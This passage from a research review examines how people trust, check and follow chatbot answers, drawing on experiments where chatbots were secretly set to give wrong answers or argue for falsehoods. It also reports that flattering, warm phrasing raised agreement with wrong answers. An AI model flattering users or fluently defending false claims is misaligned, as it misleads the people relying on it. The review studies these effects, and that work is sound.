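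Human-likeness does not always increase trust, however. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, as reported by Freire and colleagues, found that people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more of its advice, while people who credited it with feelings took slightly less. The study did not establish that either belief caused the difference, but it suggests that a chatbot may gain trust more by seeming competent than by seeming to have feelings. *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality* (Byeon, Oh and Hsieh, 2026) found that people judged information more credible when the chatbot seemed conscientious or agreeable, and less credible when it seemed extraverted or neurotic.

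Labelling a source as a machine may do little to reduce its influence. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which a chatbot argued against participants' own conspiracy theories. Their belief fell by about 12 percentage points on average, and it fell whether the researchers had called the source an AI or an expert. The chatbot moved people towards the truth here, so making chatbots less persuasive in order to protect users would also reduce this benefit.

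### The doubts users already have

Many users already know that chatbots invent things. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Among the 187 who used language models, 82% knew about invented answers and 68% said they had encountered one. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Only six people expressed unrestricted trust. Some described a sensible rule. For example, one participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

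The researchers concluded that users calibrate their trust to the context, but their survey can't show that because it didn't record how often the chatbot was right or what participants did with its answers. They recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, which probably brought in people who knew more about AI than most.

Participants could also report only the errors they had noticed. More than half of those who had encountered invented answers said they recognised them by poor quality, such as inconsistency or a clash with common sense. A well-written falsehood would not have stood out like this. One participant had never noticed an invented answer but could not rule out having been affected by one. That answer is more accurate than that of the 18% who said it had never happened to them.

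For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 Americans to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. In 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards whether or not they had found any problems, and those who trusted it more at the start flagged fewer.

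University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many participants treated a few trick questions as an audit of the chatbot. They looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, and took a professional tone, quick replies and citations as signs of reliability. Even well-chosen questions show little about reliability when there are only a few of them. A chatbot that gets one question in five wrong will still answer five in a row correctly about a third of the time, and one that gets one in twenty wrong will do so about 77% of the time.

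Trusting a chatbot more after catching it in a mistake can be rational. Someone who expected ten problems and found one has reason to think the chatbot is better than they expected. But these participants were poor at finding problems, so a low count reflected their own searching as much as the chatbot's reliability. Dietvorst's participants lost trust in a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, but they saw a clear record of those mistakes, which chatbot users rarely get.

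National surveys show that many people use AI but are wary of it. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), draws on a February survey of 5,119 American adults. About half (49%) used chatbots, and 37% of those users were very or extremely confident in their ability to use them. Yet 40% of all adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected it to do good. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, although they use AI more.

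*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June 2026 used chatbots for health-related reasons. Of these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. An earlier Pew report found that people who got health information from chatbots were more likely to call it convenient than accurate. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether people believe the information, and worry about AI's effect on society is an even worse measure of whether they doubt a particular answer.

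### Whether sceptical users behave differently

People's general attitudes toward AI correlate with whether they use chatbots at all. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited than concerned. Both figures are based on self-reports to Pew, and good experiences with chatbots may have caused some of the excitement.

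There is less evidence on whether sceptics handle an answer differently once they have it. Pew collected only opinions and self-reported behaviour, as did Ryser and colleagues. Liao and Sundar could see who used the verification tool, but they measured the effect of the false answers by credibility ratings, not by what participants did with the answers. Tolsdorf and colleagues recorded which responses people flagged, but not whether anyone would have acted on the rest. Opinions of a chatbot can also change without changing its influence, as a 2026 experiment on flattering chatbots found (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*).

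Yazan and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they recorded participants' answers and tracked the web pages they opened. Participants who said they trusted chatbots more for finding information were more likely to agree with the one in the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer and raised the odds of accepting a right one by about 70%. These effects largely offset each other, and trust had no detectable relationship with overall accuracy. More trusting participants were also less likely to visit other sources.

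People's stated trust therefore predicted how willing they were to follow the chatbot, but not how well they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Sceptics in this experiment resembled the wary user in the earlier table more than the selective one. The researchers asked about trust only after the task, so the experience may have affected people's answers. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, so scepticism helped more than it would have with a more accurate chatbot.

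Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, but that knowledge doesn't tell them which answer is mistaken. Opponents of restriction often cite this awareness, but it doesn't show that users are safe. High levels of trust, which supporters often cite, don't show that users are helpless either, because people who trust a mostly accurate chatbot may do better than people who doubt it.

Self-rated familiarity with AI and chatbots had a different pattern from trust. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who rated themselves as more familiar reached the right answer more often, and they did not do significantly worse when it was right. They were not significantly less likely to accept the wrong answer, so their advantage may have come from finding the correct answer after rejecting the chatbot's. Across all the questions, their advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

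## How often people follow wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do with wrong answers they could have caught, which surveys and confidence ratings don't show. They planted such answers in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

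### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 people worked alone, and the other 238 had a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer to the puzzle or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases. It behaved normally on any other subject. Participants then typed their own final answers.

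They consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The discrimination index is therefore

d′ = z(0.927) − z(0.798) = 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62

If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, a person with this d′ who saw one right and one wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 67% of the time. The figures are about 60% for Steyvers and colleagues' readers and 80% for Skitka's students. Shaw and Nave's participants could tell the answers apart to some extent, since they rejected wrong ones nearly three times as often as right ones, but they still adopted four wrong answers in five.

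People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, so they understate the chatbot's effect on those who did. Average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it. Participants who happened to get more puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong were not significantly less confident.

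Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. They count every adopted wrong answer as surrender and every corrected one as offloading. Across all three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time, and replaced it with a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

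The data don't fully support the labels. Someone who worked through a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as having surrendered. The 79.8% has the same problem, because the planted answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone missed 54% of the puzzles. Suppose the people who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as those working alone. Of every 100 times they consulted a wrong chatbot, they would have made an error about 54 times anyway, and the chatbot added about 26 more. It would then have misled them in over half of the 46 cases they would otherwise have got right. The true share may be smaller, because people probably opened the chat more often when they were stuck.

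The wrong answers to these puzzles matched users' own hunches, so users had no reason to check them and the errors were harder to notice than random mistakes. But the errors were also unusually easy to check, with a few seconds of arithmetic. Few errors about medicine or law have both properties, so d′ for those errors may be higher or lower than 0.62.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave all 485 participants the chatbot for every puzzle except one, chosen at random, and gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, 450 people took part online. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. The rates at which people followed the chatbot after consulting it give these values of d′:

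| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Without payment and feedback, d′ ranged from roughly zero to 0.62, so the first experiment's figure is at the favourable end. The gap between the hurried and unhurried groups was not statistically significant, and the negative value may be due to chance.

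Time pressure lowered accuracy. Without a chatbot, 46.9% of unhurried participants and 32.6% of hurried ones solved the puzzle. Hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Unhurried participants who used it that often solved 80.0% and 20.4%. Compared with working alone, right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy slightly more for hurried participants, and wrong answers lowered it slightly less, because they had fewer right answers of their own to lose. The comparison is rough, since participants chose how often to use the chatbot.

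Payment and feedback had a larger effect on discrimination. The share of wrong answers that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and they also followed slightly more of the right ones. General wariness would have lowered both rates, so these participants had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their d′ of 1.22 is about as high as that of Skitka's students. Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately, so either could account for most of the effect. Feedback also showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes, which people may seldom learn from repeated everyday conversations.

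In the same experiment, payment and feedback raised accuracy without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, but accuracy with a wrong chatbot rose only from 30.7% to 45.5%. Compared with working alone, a wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points for unmotivated people and about 19 for motivated people. Motivated people could solve more of the puzzles themselves, so they had more to lose by following a wrong answer. The figures for working alone are based on one puzzle per person, but nothing in the experiment suggests that effort makes a wrong chatbot harmless.

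### Who followed the wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of whether participants adopted a wrong answer. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of doing so by about 3.5. As in Yazan and colleagues' study, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have based their trust ratings on what they had just done.

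Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had the opposite relationship in the first experiment, where a one-standard-deviation increase cut the odds of adopting a wrong answer by about three-quarters. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps mainly because they consulted it less. Once they had read a wrong answer, they were not reliably less likely to adopt it. In the second experiment, neither trait predicted how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it.

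Both traits did appear to protect people when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and compared surrender with offloading. But participants counted as offloading only if they rejected the chatbot's answer and also solved the puzzle. People who are good at puzzles would do well on that measure even if they were no more suspicious of the chatbot than anyone else.

People who know a subject can avoid most of these errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that were right at first switched to a wrong answer after AI help only 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of their chances to be corrected by the AI, so doubting it too much was the more common failure. The 1.7% is not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, because it counts only questions the teams had already answered correctly. How well a team answered questions did not predict how well it used the AI. Mistakes included strong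 teams ignoring good advice and weak teams taking bad advice.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to decline to answer a question. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong.

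Participants in the first experiment could ask the live model each question, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers and used recordings from then on. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
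|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Recorded AI on request | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Confidence also measured | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence not measured | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with money at stake and reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
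| The same, with money at stake and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. So on about 18 of every 100 questions, the AI led participants to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have given the right one. With AI, their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

Participants with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, about the same as someone who copied every AI answer. The scoring rules accepted "green" for a turtle and "white" for the team's uniform, and two of the 18 recorded AI answers at least partly matched these, so copying every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%.

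Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. Signal detection theory, the source of d′, calls this threshold a criterion. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) attributes some chatbot hallucinations to a criterion that is too liberal, so the model answers when it should decline. On Marcoccia and colleagues' account, users can adopt the chatbot's readiness to answer along with its answer.

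Money made people more careful, but not nearly careful enough. Under the payment rule, declining to answer is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. At the averages in the first experiment with payments, someone without AI would have lost about 7 cents over the six questions and someone with AI about 38 cents, while a person who declined all six would have lost nothing. Participants with money at stake asked for the AI's advice less often, 4.93 times out of six compared with 5.44, and were right more often. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, AI did not weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know". Where money increased that willingness, it did so by a few percentage points both with and without AI.

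Showing the answer automatically made little difference in the film experiment, where "I don't know" answers almost disappeared in both versions. Shaw argues in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that showing people an AI's answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to consult it. That distinction matters for measuring who consults a chatbot and when.

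### Whether following was unreasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' deference cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and someone who has usually found chatbots right about films has good reason to prefer a chatbot's answer to a vague memory. Even an average confidence of 76 would have been about right for a chatbot that answered three-quarters of such questions correctly.

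The researchers' own checks make that expectation look reasonable. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the question about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the other five. With one of those models, participants who stopped saying "I don't know" might well have given more right answers than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually correct.

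The effect of money is better evidence of carelessness. Participants saw the same recorded answers whether or not they were paid, yet those with 10 cents at stake followed the wrong ones less often. Some unpaid participants must have had knowledge or doubts that they did not use. But they lost nothing by being wrong about a cartoon turtle, so saving the effort was not necessarily careless.

Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". He objects that when the AI is wrong, people end up wrong and more confident. Shaw told Dolan that the key issue is calibration, which he described as knowing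 when AI is helping you think and when it is doing the thinking for you. More specifically, participants mostly lacked discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The artificial error rate

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' model was wrong almost always. Current leading models are wrong far less often on ordinary questions, so neither set of experiments shows how often chatbots mislead people in daily life. If users adopt 80% of wrong answers, a chatbot that is wrong half the time will cause 40 errors per 100 consultations, and one that is wrong 5% of the time will cause four. Even in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot averaged about 51% across both kinds of puzzle, compared with 45.8% for people without it. They would have matched that 45.8% with a chatbot that was right only a little over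 a third of the time.

The objection is weaker against the share of wrong answers that people follow. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn how unreliable this chatbot was and had to rely on what they already believed about chatbots. The older research on complacency suggests that they might have checked even less if the chatbot had usually been right.

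An experiment with unscripted answers also found that people followed most of the wrong ones. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, studied 342 Chinese undergraduates, a third of whom had ordinary access to ChatGPT. For each reasoning or information task, the students with ordinary access first gave their own answer and then had up to three exchanges with the chatbot. They accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations. That is lower than in most of Shaw and Nave's conditions, but the tasks differed, and the students' reward did not depend on accuracy.

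None of these experiments put anything serious at stake. Shaw described his as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use, and told Dolan that he and Nave want to study medical, legal and educational settings next. People might check a dose of medicine far more carefully than a puzzle worth 20 cents, though the dose would also be harder to check.

The second premise of the argument for restriction is that lay users *cannot* discount wrong answers well enough. These experiments support a weaker claim, that people usually *do not* discount them when little is at stake and they get no feedback. When Shaw and Nave's participants were paid 20 cents and given immediate feedback, they rejected twice as many wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues, who also paid participants, conclude from the results that AI changes people's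 willingness to use their judgement, not their capacity for it. But even the paid participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment followed more than half of the wrong answers they read.

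## Whether people learn from experience and check answers

People who can't spot a wrong answer when they read it might still learn, over months of use, how often a chatbot is wrong. Ryser and colleagues describe a loop in which users trust a chatbot, act on its answer and adjust their trust, which gradually becomes better calibrated with experience. The loop depends on users finding out whether the answer was right. Shaw and Nave tested such feedback only together with payment.

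In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) followed people through five conversations with the same assistant. They varied the feedback and did not pay anyone for accuracy.

### Five conversations with one assistant

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students saw the correct answer after each of these four conversations.

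The fifth conversation tested what the students had learned. The assistant now always argued against the student's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The researchers chose a question the student was unsure about, and someone who is unsure may switch answers without being persuaded. The researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − confidence)/2, which averaged about 40%.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and some talked to the assistant while others saw only a one-line hint. The last question was now one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The fourth experiment added human advisers and gave feedback throughout. The table shows how many people ended the last conversation with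 the adviser's answer.

| Last conversation | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: student sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
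| Experiment 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

With feedback, people relied less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. (The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.) Even with feedback, 61% of people who were unsure of their own answer still followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times.

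The 67% in the third experiment is less alarming than it looks. These students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, but the feedback had just shown them that two of their other confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had been right four times in a row. It was reasonable to prefer the assistant's answer, even though it turned out to be wrong.

In the first experiment, feedback taught students roughly how far to rely on the assistant, but not which of its answers to reject. In the last conversation, they adopted 82% of its false answers and 76% of its true ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy on the question discussed was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

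### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved itself. In the first experiment, when the always-wrong assistant disagreed with students, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the half-right assistant, the figure fell from 77% to 54%. Without feedback, persuasion did not change systematically over the five conversations.

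The researchers conclude that people's trust in AI "is lost rather than gained", which slightly overstates their evidence. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI adviser persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it. In the last, it persuaded 90% if it had always been right. That rise was not statistically significant, but the starting figure was higher because the first conversations contained a larger share of true claims. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. A good record can therefore add some trust, though there is little room for it to grow.

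In the second experiment, students who got no feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance in people's use of older machines.

The finding about missing feedback comes from students at one American university using GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and recruited adults with an average age of 37, but everyone in it got feedback. The conversations were short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment, and all five took place in one session. Months of ordinary use might teach people more, or might get them into the habit of following the chatbot.

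### What people's own knowledge adds

Some results from the same experiments are more encouraging. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, students in the first two experiments were persuaded of true claims more often than false ones (84% against 57%). That gives a d′ of about 0.8, slightly better than the 0.62 of Shaw and Nave's first group. The third experiment did not clearly replicate this for first conversations, but across its first four conversations without feedback the rates were 81% for true claims and 48% for false ones.

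True claims had a larger advantage among people who were more confident in their own answers. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated the advantage at about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. People need some knowledge of a question to defend a correct answer against a fluent argument, and they often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

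Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge here. Participants got 45% of the answers wrong when they were at least 90% confident, partly because the researchers had picked questions that mislead people. Those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder.

Discussion seems to give true answers an advantage over false ones. When students saw only a hint naming an answer, false hints persuaded them about as often as true ones. In conversation, a chatbot arguing for a false answer sometimes gave up. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 gave up arguing for day 5 in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in the fourth experiment, but the researchers had removed the sourdough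 question by then.

The study's design may partly explain why people didn't learn to distrust the assistant, even if they could resist its false claims. Someone who is right 90% of the time about two-option questions will disagree with a perfect assistant on 10% of questions and with an always-wrong one on 90%, so frequent disagreement is a strong warning even without feedback. But someone who is right only half the time will disagree with either assistant on 50% of questions, and so can't use disagreement to tell them apart. Jones and colleagues deliberately created this second situation by choosing two questions that each student had got right and two that they had got wrong. In earlier experiments that they cite, people did learn, without feedback, how good a human adviser was, sometimes because the adviser's estimates were absurdly far from what they already knew.

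Ordinary users can test a chatbot by asking it about subjects they know well, such as their own job or home town. What they learn about its accuracy will be most reliable for subjects like these, where they need its help least.

### Human advisers, and error or deceit

People can ask other people for advice instead of a chatbot. In the fourth experiment, participants ended up with their adviser's answer in 83% of all conversations with an AI adviser and 65% of all conversations with a human one. Nobody told them which kind they had. Nearly everyone with an AI adviser guessed correctly, but those with a human adviser guessed no better than chance, so prejudice against human advice probably doesn't explain the difference.

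The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and the researchers told them which answer to defend, regardless of what they believed. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot with a stranger who may have been bluffing, so it can't show whether people would prefer a chatbot to a pharmacist.

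In the last conversation, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The gap was 32 points for humans and 15 for the AI, but that difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that people see through one another more easily than through machines. Most of the human gap also came from advisers who had to argue against their own initial answer. Advisers who defended their initial answer persuaded people 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false, a difference that could be chance. People may be poor at arguing for what they don't believe, but a sincerely mistaken friend can be nearly as convincing as one who is right.

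People also could not tell why an assistant was wrong. After four failures in the first experiment, students rated it about equally likely that the assistant had made errors (5.7 out of seven) and that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9), which was the true explanation. A user can reject a bad answer without knowing the reason for it, but the reason matters when deciding what else to trust. For example, an assistant that a company has set up to sell its products might be accurate about everything except those products.

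### Where everyday use gives feedback

Many uses of chatbots give quick, clear feedback. A cook who follows a chatbot's recipe finds out the same evening whether the cake has risen, and a programmer can run the code it writes. This feedback is still partial, since code can work on the first ten inputs and fail on an unusual one, or run without errors and leave a password exposed.

Jones and colleagues point out that in other cases the outcome may come late, have several possible causes or never become clear. It can take years to find out that financial or dietary advice was wrong. A rejected job applicant can't tell whether the chatbot's covering letter was the reason. Questions about history or other people's motives may never get a decisive answer, unless the user looks for other evidence.

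Outcomes can be a misleading guide to the quality of health advice, because many complaints clear up by themselves. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a rash, and it gives 900 of them good advice and 100 bad advice. The rash clears within a week for 95% of the first group and 80% of the second. Eighty of the 100 people with bad advice will therefore think it worked, while 45 of the 65 people whose rash persists had good advice. No single user could work out the chatbot's reliability from their own outcome, though an institution that collected thousands of outcomes might.

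Users are therefore likely to learn most about chatbots from uses where mistakes show up quickly. Vafa and colleagues' study of how people generalise suggests that some will carry the trust they gain there over to medicine or pensions. Experience could then make them more confident without making them better at judging those answers.

### Who checks

When users get no natural feedback on an answer, they can check it themselves, and most say they do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. Looking for more information online was among the most common methods, and 38.9% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to check. More than half checked to make sure the information was accurate for their own use, or before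 passing it on.

People may not behave as they report. When Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside their chatbot, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six trivia questions and 63 never did. Habits were much more divided than Warren and colleagues' survey suggests, perhaps because people have less reason to vary their behaviour over six trivia questions in a row than over a month of ordinary life.

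Differences between people predicted whether someone checked an answer far better than differences between questions did. Participants visited websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but whether its answer was wrong made no detectable difference.

Visiting more websites did not predict accuracy either. Checking was hard in this experiment because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. For example, French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname, but it is a French territory and the question asked for a country. Yazan and colleagues also suspect that participants stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Something else about people who use several tools may therefore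 explain their accuracy.

These figures probably overstate how often people ordinarily check answers. The search button encouraged participants to check, they knew that a browser extension was recording the pages they visited, and many people dropped out when asked to install it.

Researchers disagree about whether trust reduces checking. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, more trusting participants opened fewer outside sources and were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users, mostly students in technical subjects, and found no such link (the correlation between trust and checking was 0.01). Two-thirds agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Pyae argues that people can trust a chatbot and still check its answers as a matter of routine. But the survey measured trust and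 checking with a single question each, and people who think they ought to check may say that they do. Yazan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because it recorded what people did, though it covered only one sitting.

Yazan and colleagues showed half of their participants the same answers rewritten in a warmer tone, with emojis, emotional words and an opening "Amazing question!". The warmer tone did not change how often participants checked answers, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong one. The researchers stress that the effect on agreement was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people more willing to agree with whatever they read. Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy.

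### Behaviour that goes with overreliance

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance on a chatbot in the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 participants. The participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's responses, such as false admission prices, and the chatbot defended them when challenged. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by how many of these errors remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's performance with and without the chatbot.

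The researchers used a computer program to group similar stretches of activity, then compared the groups' scores. Participants who kept fewer errors tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot, then read its answer and worked from their own understanding. They pasted text one to three times a minute and often edited it. Participants who relied far too much on the chatbot pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and in the ranking task some went back to the chatbot for every item.

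In a fifth pattern, which looked like caution, nine participants in groups with high overreliance paused over the ranking task, then typed follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Participants who worked this way often accepted the chatbot's explanation, and one wrote that "it convinced me". They had sensed a problem but raised it with the chatbot that had made the error. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest this is risky because a chatbot can argue fluently for a wrong answer, though questioning did sometimes make theirs back down.

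These patterns are only clues to overreliance. The program found 154 groups of behaviour, only 18 of which had markedly high or low overreliance, and some contained fewer than ten people. Pasting a paragraph also carries over any error inside it, so the link between pasting and uncorrected errors is partly built into the measure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tight deadlines or low motivation could produce the same behaviour in someone who doesn't especially trust the chatbot.

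Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly in ordinary use. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, based on a large sample of conversations with its chatbot Claude, reports that when Claude produces something that looks finished, such as a document or an app, users are 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. But conversation records can't show what people did next, and someone who receives an app may test it by opening it.

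## Health advice: users compared with their usual sources

Most of the experiments described so far compared using a chatbot with working alone. Someone who feels ill at home can also search the web, read a health service's website or ask a relative. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with these ordinary sources in a randomised trial of 1,298 British adults.

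### Three chatbots and a control group

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions each case might involve. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

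Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose one of the five options and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old.

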